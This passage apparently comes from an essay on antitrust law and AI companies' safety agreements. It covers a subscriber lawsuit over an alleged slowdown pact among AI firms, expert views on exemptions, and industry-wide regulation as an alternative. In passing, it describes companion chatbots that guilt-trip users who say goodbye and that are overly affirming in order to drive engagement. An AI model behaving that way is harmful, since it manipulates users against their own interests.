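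Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and said the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The subscribers suing the companies treat Amodei's statement as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. They object only to "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). As of early October, the court had not certified the case as a class action (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

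The case concerns the pace of development and does not directly involve flattery or engagement. But its reasoning would apply more easily to some agreements than to others. If companion app companies agreed to stop their chatbots from guilt-tripping users who say goodbye, a subscriber would struggle to show that the product had become worse. But if they agreed to make their chatbots less affirming or to end chats after an hour, many subscribers could honestly say they had lost something they liked. Agreements to correct the faults that competition is least likely to fix therefore probably carry the greatest legal risk.

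Most of the antitrust specialists who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI &amp; Antitrust* (2026) thought existing law was adequate. They opposed a special exemption but thought official guidance would help, such as letters in which the Department of Justice responds to a company's plan in advance. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could handle safety within current law. Another doubted that courts could weigh safety against lost competition, citing a Supreme Court case that engineers lost after defending a ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure.

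The Trump administration called the companies' request for a broader exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The term implies that the exemption would mainly protect the companies from new competitors.

A law that applied to every company would avoid the problem, because rivals would not need to make an agreement with each other. The subscribers in *Buist* say they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation. California's abandoned clause would have set such a rule for companion apps in that state. A company that says competition forces it to pursue engagement could support a better-drafted version with little risk of losing customers to rivals, since the law would bind them too.
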